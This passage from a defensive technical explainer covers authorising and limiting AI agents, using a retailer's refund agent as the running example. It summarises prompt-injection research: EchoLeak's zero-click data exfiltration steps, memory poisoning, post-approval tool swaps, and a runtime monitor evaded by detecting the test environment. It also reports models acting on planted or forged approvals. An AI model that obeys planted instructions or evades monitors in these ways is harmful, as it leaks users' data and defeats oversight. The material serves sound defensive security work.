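| D1 | The machine's software, where policy requires evidence of it | An approved version of the platform |
| D2 | That the grant and any other evidence belong to this connection | A new proof, signed for this connection |
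| D3 | Service, tenant and environment | The British shop's live system |
| D4 | The agent or program that is acting | The support agent, not a stock agent on the same machine |
| D5 | Task or delegation | Task 8841 |
| D6 | Tool, target and operation | A refund on order 1042 |
| D7 | The permissions that actually apply | £38, within the payment company's own limits |

In the Irish example, the request fails at D3. The numbers help developers report which check failed and do not rank the checks by importance. For D7, the service allows only what appears in all three of the following sets:

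C_effective = C_grant ∩ C_policy ∩ C_request

An agent can use a capability only if it is in the verified grant, allowed by the service's own policy, and requested for the current task. If a grant mistakenly included supplier payments, the agent still could not make one unless the policy allowed it and it was requested for the task.

D2 requires a calculation. Both ends of a TLS connection can derive a secret value from it that outsiders can't compute:

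E = Exporter(connection, label, context)

The context contains the intended service, a hash of the grant, the task, the target and a fresh random value chosen by the service. The agent's key signs a proof that includes hashes of E and of the context. The service computes both hashes itself and compares them with those in the proof. The comparison fails if someone copies the proof to another connection, where E differs, or uses it for another task, which changes the context. The service records the proof as accepted before it reports success to the application, so that nobody can use the proof again.

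In Okutomi's title, "channel" means a single transport connection rather than a messaging service such as Slack or WhatsApp. If that connection drops while the agent is waiting for the warehouse, the platform needs a new proof even though the task is unchanged. Many companies end the TLS connection at a load balancer, which passes the request to the server behind it. That server can't calculate E, so this method doesn't work there. The draft lists what a separate design for gateways would have to specify but doesn't provide one.

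Okutomi's document is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard, and the revision of 30 July 2026 expires on 31 January 2027. It contains rules for accepting requests but doesn't define the message formats that two companies would need to use it together. It includes a sample calculation for checking how software encodes the context, but no results from a working system. The retailer can still use the distinction between observed and expected values, because comparing a tenant with a stored record requires no new format.

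### How a read-only task can become a payment

Agents are more likely to use authority in the wrong context when they pass work to one another. Suppose the retailer adds one agent that reads invoices and another that pays suppliers.

1. Alice asks the support agent whether the courier's invoice 77, for returning the kettle, is correct.
2. The support agent writes to the invoice agent, "Check invoice 77 against order 1042. Don't change anything."
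3. The invoice agent finds that the invoice is correct but unpaid. It writes to the payment agent, "Invoice 77 is correct and still open. Please deal with it."
4. The payment agent uses its own credentials to pay the courier.

Nobody attacked the system, and each agent had valid credentials. The restriction existed only as a sentence in the second message, and the third message left it out. A token that recorded all three agents would help the retailer find out what happened, but it wouldn't have stopped the payment. Under RFC 8693, a service decides whether to allow a request based on the user, the permissions and the current agent, and treats earlier agents in the chain as information only.

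The restriction needs to be part of the grant. The support agent would receive permission to read invoice 77 and could pass on no more than that. The payment agent could then check whether the retailer had paid the invoice, but the payment system would refuse to pay it under that grant. This works only if the payment agent can't use its own broader credentials, because using them would make it a confused deputy. The platform should select the credential for each task and keep the one for scheduled supplier payments out of this task.

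Okutomi sets similar conditions for passing on authority. The new grant can't exceed the one it came from, and it must identify the receiving agent's own key. An agent can't prove delegation by knowing the original task's number or holding the first agent's private key. Even separate keys may not distinguish two agents, because a program that creates another agent might keep access to the new agent's key. A service that needs to rule this out would require evidence about how the new agent's machine protects the key.

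### How DelegateGuard narrows a grant

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) turn the idea of shrinking authority into rules that ordinary software can check. They write a grant as

G = (h, p, L, O, S, d, r)

Here h is the agent that holds it, p is the purpose, L is the set of data labels the agent may handle, O is the set of permitted operations and S is the set of permitted destinations. The number d limits how many more times agents can pass the authority on, and r records whether someone has revoked it. An agent with grant G_p can create a grant G_c for another agent only if

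p_c is within p_p, L_c ⊆ L_p, O_c ⊆ O_p, S_c ⊆ S_p and d_c < d_p

For Alice's question, the three grants could look like this.

| Field | Support agent | Invoice agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | `invoice` | `invoice/check` | `invoice/check/status` |
| Data | Invoices, orders | Invoices, orders | Invoices |
| Operations | Read, send, delegate | Read, send, delegate | Read, send |
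| Destinations | Alice's conversation, internal notes | Internal notes | Internal notes |
| Further delegations | 2 | 1 | 0 |

None of the grants includes a payment operation. If the invoice agent tried to add one to the payment agent's grant, DelegateGuard would refuse to create the grant. When an agent proposes an action, the software checks the holder, purpose, data, operation and destination against the grant. It also checks that nobody has revoked the grant or any grant above it. If Alice cancelled her request, a job the payment agent had already queued would fail when it ran.

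A trusted component called an adapter creates the first grant from a template for the type of task. The databases and mail systems that supply the data attach the labels. DelegateGuard doesn't infer what Alice meant, so if an adapter misread "check the invoice" as "settle the invoice", it would give the support agent permission to pay.

### Tests of DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five office tasks, including sorting email, summarising a contract and reviewing code. They planted instructions by three routes: tool results, shared memory and messages between agents. With these instructions they tried to send data to an unauthorised destination, create a grant with extra authority, or act after someone had revoked the task. Combining the five tasks, three routes and three goals gave 45 cases.

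Across 45 attack cases, two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the harmful action 42 and 44 times respectively, and DelegateGuard blocked it every time. Each attack broke a written rule, so DelegateGuard was certain to block it if the code worked. DelegateGuard also allowed all 45 harmless actions in a matching test.

A longer test let agents exchange messages, read the reason for a refusal and try again. Over 90 runs, half of them with attacks, Qwen2.5-7B proposed 102 unsafe actions. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs without protection and in nine with DelegateGuard. All 45 runs without attacks finished their task.

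The nine leaks came from the code-review task, where the agent put the secret in a public comment it had permission to post. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any rule that ignores a message's content has this weakness, because if it allows a harmless message to a public destination, it must also allow a secret one with the same labels, purpose and destination. The retailer would have this problem if its agent replied to public product reviews, because permission to post a reply would also let a manipulated agent post a customer's address.

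In a further set of attacks, a monitor that blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate actions. A simple list of allowed destinations allowed leaks in the same three cases as DelegateGuard, along with ten other actions that DelegateGuard refused. In five of these, an agent acted after cancellation, and in the other five it sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. Delegated grants therefore improve on a plain list in revocation and control over data, but do no better in the basic test of sending data outside.

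The first grant matters more than any later check. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary external destination to the first grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The rule that authority may only shrink gave no protection, because every later grant could legitimately inherit the extra destination. The retailer should start from a template with no external destinations and have a person confirm each addition.

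### When the agent that approves is compromised

Some systems have one agent review another's work. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested whether this can protect a system if an attacker controls the reviewer. In their system, a Supervisor routes each task, a Researcher gathers information, a Validator decides whether to approve the action, and an Executor carries it out on a store of emails. The Supervisor and the Executor's checks are ordinary software, while the Researcher and Validator use the model Gemma 4 31B.

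Before acting, the Executor can require both a signed, single-use token for the particular task and approval from a policy check. The policy check looks at the proposed action and the data it affects, without reading the Validator's reasons. The researchers ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each.

In the first attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a program that forged approvals and gave it the signing key. Every unsafe action went through without the Executor's checks, but none did with both checks on, even though the Validator still forged approvals in every case. The researchers then tested each check alone in a single run of the 60 tasks. The policy check blocked every unsafe action, while the token check gave no protection.

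The token failed because the attacker could sign a valid one. It would still stop an attacker without the key from forging an approval or reusing an old one, but the study didn't test that. For the retailer, a signature on a refund request shows which program made the request, but the payment system still has to check whether that program may ask for this refund.

The first version of the policy used the same labels that the researchers used to score the results, so it was certain to succeed. They repeated the attacks with a separate, handwritten list of permitted actions, and again no unsafe action went through. However, the same team wrote the list and the tasks, and the list matched the labels on all 60 tasks. The results show that a correct policy can contain a compromised reviewer, but they don't show how easily a company can write such a policy.

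In the second attack, the Researcher retrieved a document that falsely claimed someone had already approved the task. This led to no unsafe actions, even without the Executor's checks. But the Validator treated the claim as suspicious and, with the checks on, blocked 49.1% of legitimate tasks. Adding a separate call to the same model, which removed such claims before the Validator read them, reduced this to 7.4%. The Validator then wrongly approved 4.2% of unsafe tasks, so security depended on the fixed policy check, which stopped them. The planted claims were obvious, so the filter might do worse against subtler ones.

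### Permission to speak, approve and execute

An agent that delivers an approval doesn't need the right to give one. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates permission to send information, to authorise an action and to have a tool carry it out, which are easy to confuse in a single message. For Alice's refund, the retailer could assign these permissions like this.

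| Party | May send a message about the refund | May approve it | May have it carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Through the agent |
| Support agent | Yes | No | May request it, with proof of approval |
| Payment system | Yes, to report the result | No | Yes, after checking the proof |

If Bob tells the agent that Alice has approved the refund, his message doesn't prove that she has, even if it is true. The agent can pass the message to the payment system, but the payment system needs proof from Alice.

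For actions that need several approvals, Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut. Let 𝒬_x be the collection of groups whose joint approval is enough for action x. Then

κ(x) = min |Q| over all Q in 𝒬_x

The cut is the smallest number of approvers an attacker must control to produce a valid but false approval. It is one if any support lead can approve a refund, and two if the retailer requires any two of three leads. The cut of two assumes that the leads' credentials are kept separate. If a single connector held all their signing keys, the cut would fall to one.

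Zhu and colleagues measured how often models requested an action with an invalid proof. GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% of trials, Claude Sonnet 5 in none, Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The tool carried out none of these requests, but as with DelegateGuard, this result follows from its rule, which was to check each proof before acting. After each of 257 refusals, the researchers gave the model an up-to-date record of the facts, and it chose a safe next step every time, such as asking for confirmation. A refusal that includes the correct facts may therefore help an agent recover.

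A valid proof can still support a false claim. A separate test with Llama simulated an attacker who controlled enough approvers to meet the policy. The model requested every false action and the tool carried each one out, because the tool could check who had approved the claim but not whether it was true. If two support leads wrongly confirmed that the kettle had arrived, the payment system would accept their approval, so the retailer would also need to check the warehouse record.

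Showing a model verified identities didn't reliably help either. In one test, Claude and Nemotron were at least 33 percentage points more willing to act on false claims when the approval had an authenticated, authorised source. Their willingness to act on true claims rose by a similar amount, so they were no better at telling true claims from false ones. In another test, a verified identity reduced how often Nemotron acted on false claims from 50% to zero, but also made it much less willing to act on true ones. The tasks were artificial, and the researchers excluded some models from some tests because of how those models behaved in trials, so the percentages don't predict how often deployed agents will fail. The results do support having the tool check the proof instead of describing it to the model.

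### What frameworks and standards leave out

Dantuluri and Sundi looked for these protections in widely used software. They drew up eight requirements, which say that the system should trace authority to a person, narrow it at each handover, tie credentials to their holder, keep them short-lived, replace keys regularly, pass on revocations, keep a reliable audit record and make decisions outside the model.

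The agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default. The researchers tested LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. Mellafe Zuvic had reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph by looking for checks on argument values. The Model Context Protocol met some of the requirements at least partly, but not the one on narrowing authority.

They also compared nine standards and credential formats and found that none covered all eight requirements. Token Exchange can record a chain of delegation but only partly covers narrowing authority, while DPoP only ties a token to its holder. The Macaroons and Biscuit formats let a holder add restrictions to a token but not remove them. Both fully cover tracing authority, narrowing it and making decisions outside the model, but cover the other five requirements only partly or not at all. No standard yet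 combines these parts so that each agent in a chain receives a narrower, short-lived token that only it can use.

The mapping depends on how one reads each document. Dantuluri and Sundi's two tables differ on whether the Model Context Protocol partly covers key replacement, revocation and audit. This difference doesn't affect the central finding, because both tables list the protocol as not narrowing authority between agents.

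A broker built to show that the parts can work together stands between agents and tools. At each handover, it issues a narrower token for the receiving agent, and it checks the token again when that agent calls a tool. It resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, an attacker who controlled the last agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. The size of this gap depends partly on the number of actions chosen for the simulation. The more useful result is that adding tools did not increase what the attacker could reach.

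As the researchers expected, one attack succeeded, in which the attacker could present the victim agent's identity as well as its token. The broker's strength therefore depends on how the platform identifies each running program, just as the binding record depends on identifying the sender. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They haven't released the broker or tested it with a live model.

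### Adoption and standards work

Many services lack even basic authentication. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote Model Context Protocol servers. More than 40% offered tools with no authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers the study tested had at least one authentication flaw. A token limited to Alice's refund would add little protection on such a server, because the server might not check it. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that could reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated and let that person challenge it afterwards.

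The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering practical guidance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), is a draft concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. NIST (2026) released it on 5 February and accepted comments until 2 April. NIST asked organisations which standards they already use, how they identify and authorise agents, how they keep records that nobody can later deny, and how they limit prompt injection.

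The concept paper proposes a project and sets no requirements for companies. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describes the aim as practical guidelines based on existing standards. The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the paper uses "AI". The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Galluzzo, one of the paper's authors, is due to present the next steps on 10 November 2026.

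The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, published South's white paper in October 2025. South concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when a user is present and the agent stays within one organisation's systems, but may fall short when work continues without the user, crosses between companies or involves several people with different rights. The white paper recommends that companies adopt common, detailed profiles of existing standards, because separate identity systems from each vendor would force developers to repeat work and would create different security weaknesses.

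Alice's refund involves more than one company, and the agent finishes it while she is away from her desk. The retailer can already use the three OAuth extensions for this refund, provided the payment company supports them and both agree on what a `refund` entry contains. If the payment company accepts only an ordinary API key, the retailer can keep that key in its own gateway and check Alice's authority there, but the payment company must still trust the retailer about who requested the refund.

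## How much damage a manipulated model can still do

A gateway that holds the payment key protects the retailer only if its rules prevent a manipulated agent from doing much damage. To measure the possible damage, the retailer can assume that an attacker controls the model completely and can make it propose any call. The damage then depends only on which calls the platform will run.

### The reach of a session

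Let C be the set of all calls that the agent's credentials could make. Each restriction the platform enforces is a test ρ_i that a call c passes or fails under the binding record B. The session's reach is the set of calls that pass every test:

R(B) = { c ∈ C : ρ_1(c, B) ∧ ρ_2(c, B) ∧ … ∧ ρ_n(c, B) }

If the platform adds one more test, the reach becomes

R′(B) = R(B) ∩ { c : ρ_{n+1}(c, B) }

When an extra restriction acts as a further condition, R′(B) lies inside R(B), so the restriction can remove calls but never add any. A rule that also allows a call whenever a reviewing model approves it, as ToolFence's does, makes the reach larger.

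Some limits depend on earlier calls, such as a maximum of five refunds per session. For these, let H(B) be the set of call sequences that the platform would run, and let ℓ(c) be the money lost through call c. The greatest possible loss is

L(B) = max over h in H(B) of Σ ℓ(c), summing over the calls c in h

A new restriction removes sequences from H(B), so it can't raise this maximum.

### The loss calculation for refunds

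Suppose the retailer has an American shop where the agent can refund 10,000 recent orders. The figures here are invented.

| What the platform enforces | Most refunds | Most per refund | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the limits of a shared payment key | 10,000 | $500 | $5,000,000 |
| Alice's binding, with her 40 orders and lower limit | 40 | $200 | $8,000 |
| The same, with five refunds in a one-hour session | 5 | $200 | $1,000 |
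| The same, bound to one order and one refund | 1 | $200 | $200 |

Under several assumptions, Alice's binding reduces the maximum loss by a factor of 625, and the two tighter limits reduce it by another factor of 40.

- Mediation is complete, so every refund passes through the check. If the agent can reach the payment system through a shell, the first row applies again.
- The record identifies the right person, and the attacker can't change the record or the policy.
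- The policy and the code that applies it are correct. A bug like the one in ScopeGate's early version could remove the limit on the amount.
- The payment system refunds each order only once. Otherwise, the agent could repeat a $200 refund on the same order.
- The platform counts simultaneous calls correctly, so that ten refunds proposed together can't all pass as the fifth.

The limit of five refunds also applies per session, so an attacker who controlled the model in eight one-hour sessions could refund all 40 orders and cause the full $8,000 loss in one working day. The retailer therefore needs a daily limit too, and a limit across all support leads' sessions if the same planted text reaches several of them.

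Actual losses may be much lower than the upper bounds in the table. If the platform sends every refund to the original payment card, for example, a thief profits only from orders that the thief or an accomplice placed. The retailer could still lose money on refunds to customers who did nothing wrong.

The retailer can add up refunds because each has a known amount, but it can't total the harm from leaked data in the same way. A customer's address might be worth almost nothing to most attackers but endanger someone who is hiding from a violent partner. Anyone who receives the address can copy it, and it may reveal more when combined with a delivery date. Limiting the number of messages doesn't help much, because one message can contain all 40 addresses. The retailer can limit which records the agent reads and where it can send them, but it can't calculate a reliable maximum loss from those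 limits.

### EchoLeak and the user's own rights

An attack can also stay entirely within the user's permissions. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a person's email and files. The company Aim Security developed the attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

1. The attacker sends an employee an email with hidden instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary request to the recipient. Microsoft's prompt-injection filter doesn't recognise it.
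2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the email, Copilot puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. It writes the address in an unusual Markdown format that the link filter misses.
4. The employee's app tries to load the image automatically. It would block the attacker's site, so the address goes through a Microsoft Teams preview service on the list of allowed sites. That service contacts the attacker's server, which receives the details.

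The employee didn't have to click anything, and the email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June, with no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. In that attack, the request carrying the stolen data came from the research agent's servers, so the victim's company might have found no trace of it on its own machines.

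A correct binding record would not have stopped EchoLeak. The employee had asked the question and had the right to read the documents, so the condition for a confused deputy doesn't hold. Siu and colleagues consider an action secure only if the agent is pursuing an authorised objective, the action serves that objective, its instructions come from an authenticated source, and information stays within permission boundaries. Session binding authenticates the user but can't show whether an action followed the user's request or the attacker's email.

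Removing tools would have helped only partly, because Copilot had no tool for sending email and the data leaked through its answer. The retailer's list of sites that links may point to would also have to exclude services that fetch other URLs on request.

### Permitted calls that combine into harm

Siu and colleagues also note that actions that are safe individually can violate security when combined. Suppose the retailer adds a tool that sends a replacement for a broken item. Either a refund or a replacement might be acceptable for an order, but a customer who gets both has the goods without paying for them. The platform can prevent this with a rule against issuing both, but only if someone anticipates the combination.

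Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested a less obvious combination in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. In their example, Emily wants to learn the diagnosis of her former husband, Mark, from an agent that holds his records. She gives the agent a shared page of true and false statements about him and asks it to delete the false ones. No single deletion reveals anything private, but Emily can read the true statements that remain.

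In another attack, Emily emails the agent to ask for a reply containing only the word "completed", while a shared page in the note-taking service Notion contains an instruction to write down the details of Mark's case. The disclosure happens on a different channel from the request, so an agent that checks consent within a single conversation may not connect the two. If the platform had bound the agent's output to the email conversation, the agent could not have written to the page, either to disclose the details or to do ordinary shared work.

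Shim and colleagues first tested these attacks, and a third that presented disclosure as teamwork, on an agent whose prompt described a strict consent procedure. The attacks leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items, while older attacks leaked at most 3.0%.

Shim and colleagues' own system, FlowSeal, labels each private record with its owner and tracks which records the agent has read. Before every write, ordinary code checks the destination. If the destination is neither approved nor banned, a separate model compares the proposed text with the private records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". Across eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best other defence. The separate model can still make mistakes, and the researchers did not try to defend against prompt injection.

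### What tracking the origin of data adds

The binding record identifies who asked for a call, but not where the text in the call's arguments came from. Suppose Alice asks the agent to tell the customer on order 1042 about a refund. A planted note leads the model to include another customer's address from order 1077, which Alice is also allowed to read. The call to `notify_customer` passes because Alice may message the customer on order 1042 and the message is free text. If the address had kept a label naming its source and permitted readers, the platform could have refused to send it to that customer.

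CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, attaches such labels. It builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. CaMeL would handle Alice's message in four steps.

1. The planning model reads Alice's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It calls `read_order` and stores the result without showing it to the planning model.
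3. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the refund amount from the stored text.
4. Before `notify_customer` runs, the interpreter checks the labels on every value in the call against a policy.

A planted note can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it, but it could still make the second model return the wrong value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) gives this as the reason separating the two models is not enough without labels.

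Labels can't replace identity checks. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if the platform mistook Bob for Alice, the planning model would write a program for the refund Bob requested and the interpreter would run it.

The tracking can also miss a dependency. Suppose a program sets `hold = False` and changes it to `True` only if a customer's note mentions fraud. If the note doesn't, `hold` keeps its trusted label even though its value depended on the note. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found this gap in CaMeL's tracking. They add that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and advise reviewers to examine those exceptions closely.

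*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes another gap, which appears when agents pass work to one another. In its demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. Each agent used CaMeL, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its written request to a notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted. The notification agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

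One proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every inter-agent request into instructions for the receiving agent's planning model and data that the planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any request whose instructions depend on a tool result.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security on MultiAgentDojo, a multi-agent version of the AgentDojo benchmark, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and set-up. They measured the cost on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinator divides industrial maintenance work among four specialised agents.

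| Set-up | Attack success, five models | Change in tasks completed, five models | Change, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | −21.6 points | −13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | −24.8 points | −14.3 points |

Most of the drop in performance came from CaMeL itself, and the drop was smaller for stronger models. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before any results arrived. The retailer's agent would have this problem when it read order 1042 and learned that the replacement was order 1077.

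GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these attacks were too weak to test CaMeL on that model. The researchers also set no data policies, so they tested whether an attacker could add steps to a plan, not whether the labels stopped leaks. Untrusted data can still affect which of the program's existing steps run. If the program refunds any order whose notes report damage, a customer can get a refund by writing a false note.

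### Memory shared between sessions

An attack can outlast a session through the agent's memory, the notes it keeps for later sessions. A planted note saved at 14:10 remains in memory after Alice's binding record expires at 14:30. If the agent retrieves the note in each of her later sessions, the attacker gets a new allowance of five refunds every hour.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested attacks in which a web page, document or tool result causes an agent to save false information. On OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes, the attacks placed their content in memory 50.46% of the time on average, and the average rate of later retrieval was 41.05%. Existing defences against prompt injection missed some of the attacks because a false fact doesn't have to look like an instruction. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) reports that agents that resisted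 attacks within a single request were still vulnerable to planted text that took effect in a later one.

Dash and colleagues did not cover memory shared by several people, which can cause harm even without an attacker. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 763 login records from 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the notes the agent retrieved included someone else's login. The agents rarely used these logins when the notes described ordinary past sessions.

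When So and colleagues replaced the user's own login with another person's and presented it as the user's, seven models used the wrong account in 80% to 94% of runs. Naming the owner in each note reduced wrong-account use from 92 to 1 of 305 matched runs, but a wrong name brought back much of the misuse. The name must therefore come from an authenticated source, and So and colleagues regard naming the owner as a second layer behind access control. Only separate stores for each user kept other people's logins out of the prompt.

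The retailer should keep credentials out of memory, because an agent with someone else's login can bypass the binding record. For other notes, it can follow the rule in *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, that saving something to shared memory must never widen its scope. A note from Bob's session would then be available only to Bob until an authorised person shared it.

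### A stolen chat account or a compromised platform

If a thief takes over Alice's Slack account, every identity check succeeds and the thief has all her permissions. The last row of the loss table no longer applies, because the thief can name a new order in each request. Losses can reach $1,000 per session and $8,000 per day, unless a lower daily limit applies. Requiring a passkey for each approval would still help, unless the thief also has the device that holds it.

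An attacker who controls the platform can rewrite the binding records, switch off the checks and use the payment key directly, so the maximum loss is again $5,000,000. Only limits that someone else enforces still work, so the retailer should ask the payment company to cap the key. A cap of $2,000 a day, for example, would hold whatever happened to the retailer's software.

An SC Media article by an author from the security company Sophos also recommends assuming that attackers will compromise the model, and keeping credentials in a separate program, such as a gateway. The retailer still has to protect that program.

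### A tool whose code changes after approval

The calculation so far depends on each tool doing only what its name and arguments indicate. An update can change what a tool does without changing anything the model or the policy check receives. For example, the model proposes a legitimate refund and the platform allows it, but new code inside the tool also does something else.

Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, tested this attack on seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They wrote a harmless tool for tidying text, had it approved, and then installed an update with the same name, description and inputs. When a user asked for a text to be tidied, the updated tool did so and also secretly sent a fake credential to a test server, placed an order on a test service, or overwrote a separate file.

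In the main experiment of 2,100 tasks, the hidden action succeeded in 100.0% of tasks (rounded), and users received the correctly tidied text in 99.6%. The paper's overall averages are 97.6% for the hidden action and 95.9% for the correct text. When the researchers instead put instructions in the updated tool's description, the attack succeeded in only 20.2% of tasks. That version relies on the model following the instructions and making an extra call, which code inside the tool doesn't require.

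Kan and colleagues tried three kinds of defence.

- **Comparing files.** A check that rejected updates differing too much from the approved file could not separate good updates from bad ones. The setting that stopped all three malicious updates also rejected 22 of 40 legitimate ones.
- **Reviewing the code.** A scanner using a language model rejected 98.3% of malicious updates in readable code. After the researchers disguised the code, the attack succeeded in 85.0% of tasks.
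- **Watching the tool run.** A monitor detected all 30 malicious runs in an isolated test environment and raised no false alarms in 30 harmless ones. A version that could recognise the test environment behaved normally there and attacked in ordinary use. In a test on long documents, each check took almost two minutes on average.

The results show that a tool approved by name can stay approved after the code that someone examined has been replaced. They don't show how often such attacks occur, because the researchers wrote all the tools themselves and assumed that the attacker already controlled the tool's updates.

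Kan and colleagues conclude that approval should apply to a tool's exact code. The retailer could store a hash of the code and its dependencies with each permitted tool, and refuse to run a version with a different hash until someone had reviewed it. A matching hash shows that the code hasn't changed, but not that it is harmless, so the tool should also run with few privileges, and code from an outside supplier should never hold the shared payment key. If the tool runs on another company's server, the retailer can't hash the code and has to limit the credentials it sends instead.

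### What binding costs

Any restriction that blocks harmful calls may also block useful ones, as the list of approved payees did in the aiAuthZ tests. According to the SC Media article, companies' trials of agents have failed because the agents had too many constraints to be useful. Staff whose requests are constantly refused may also go back to a shared login, which would again give a manipulated model the widest reach.

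Policies need maintenance as orders, staff and tools change. Before testing CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code for results it hasn't received. They call this a modest one-time task for operators, but the retailer would have to repeat it whenever an update changed a tool's output. Hashing the code adds a review for every update, and postponing those reviews would delay security fixes.

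Separate sessions and memories also make the agent less convenient. Alice may have to repeat some details when she changes channels, even if the platform moves her task across, and the agent can't use Bob's notes to help her without permission. In the study by So and colleagues, even naming the owner in each note led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks when the notes contained only the user's own logins.

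The retailer can compare these costs with the reduction in possible loss. Suppose that binding each session to one order interrupts legitimate work in one session in ten, at a cost of $5 in staff time per interruption. The average cost is then 50 cents a session. Compared with allowing five refunds, the tighter limit saves at most $800 in a session that an attacker controls, so it pays for itself only if attackers control more than one session in 1,600.

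Replacing the shared key with Alice's binding cuts the maximum loss by $4,992,000. At the same cost per session, it would pay for itself if attackers controlled about one session in ten million. The actual thresholds would be higher if attackers usually took less than the maximum, and lower if the restrictions also prevented data leaks. The retailer should adopt Alice's binding in any case, and could apply the one-order limit only to sessions in which the agent reads text from customers.
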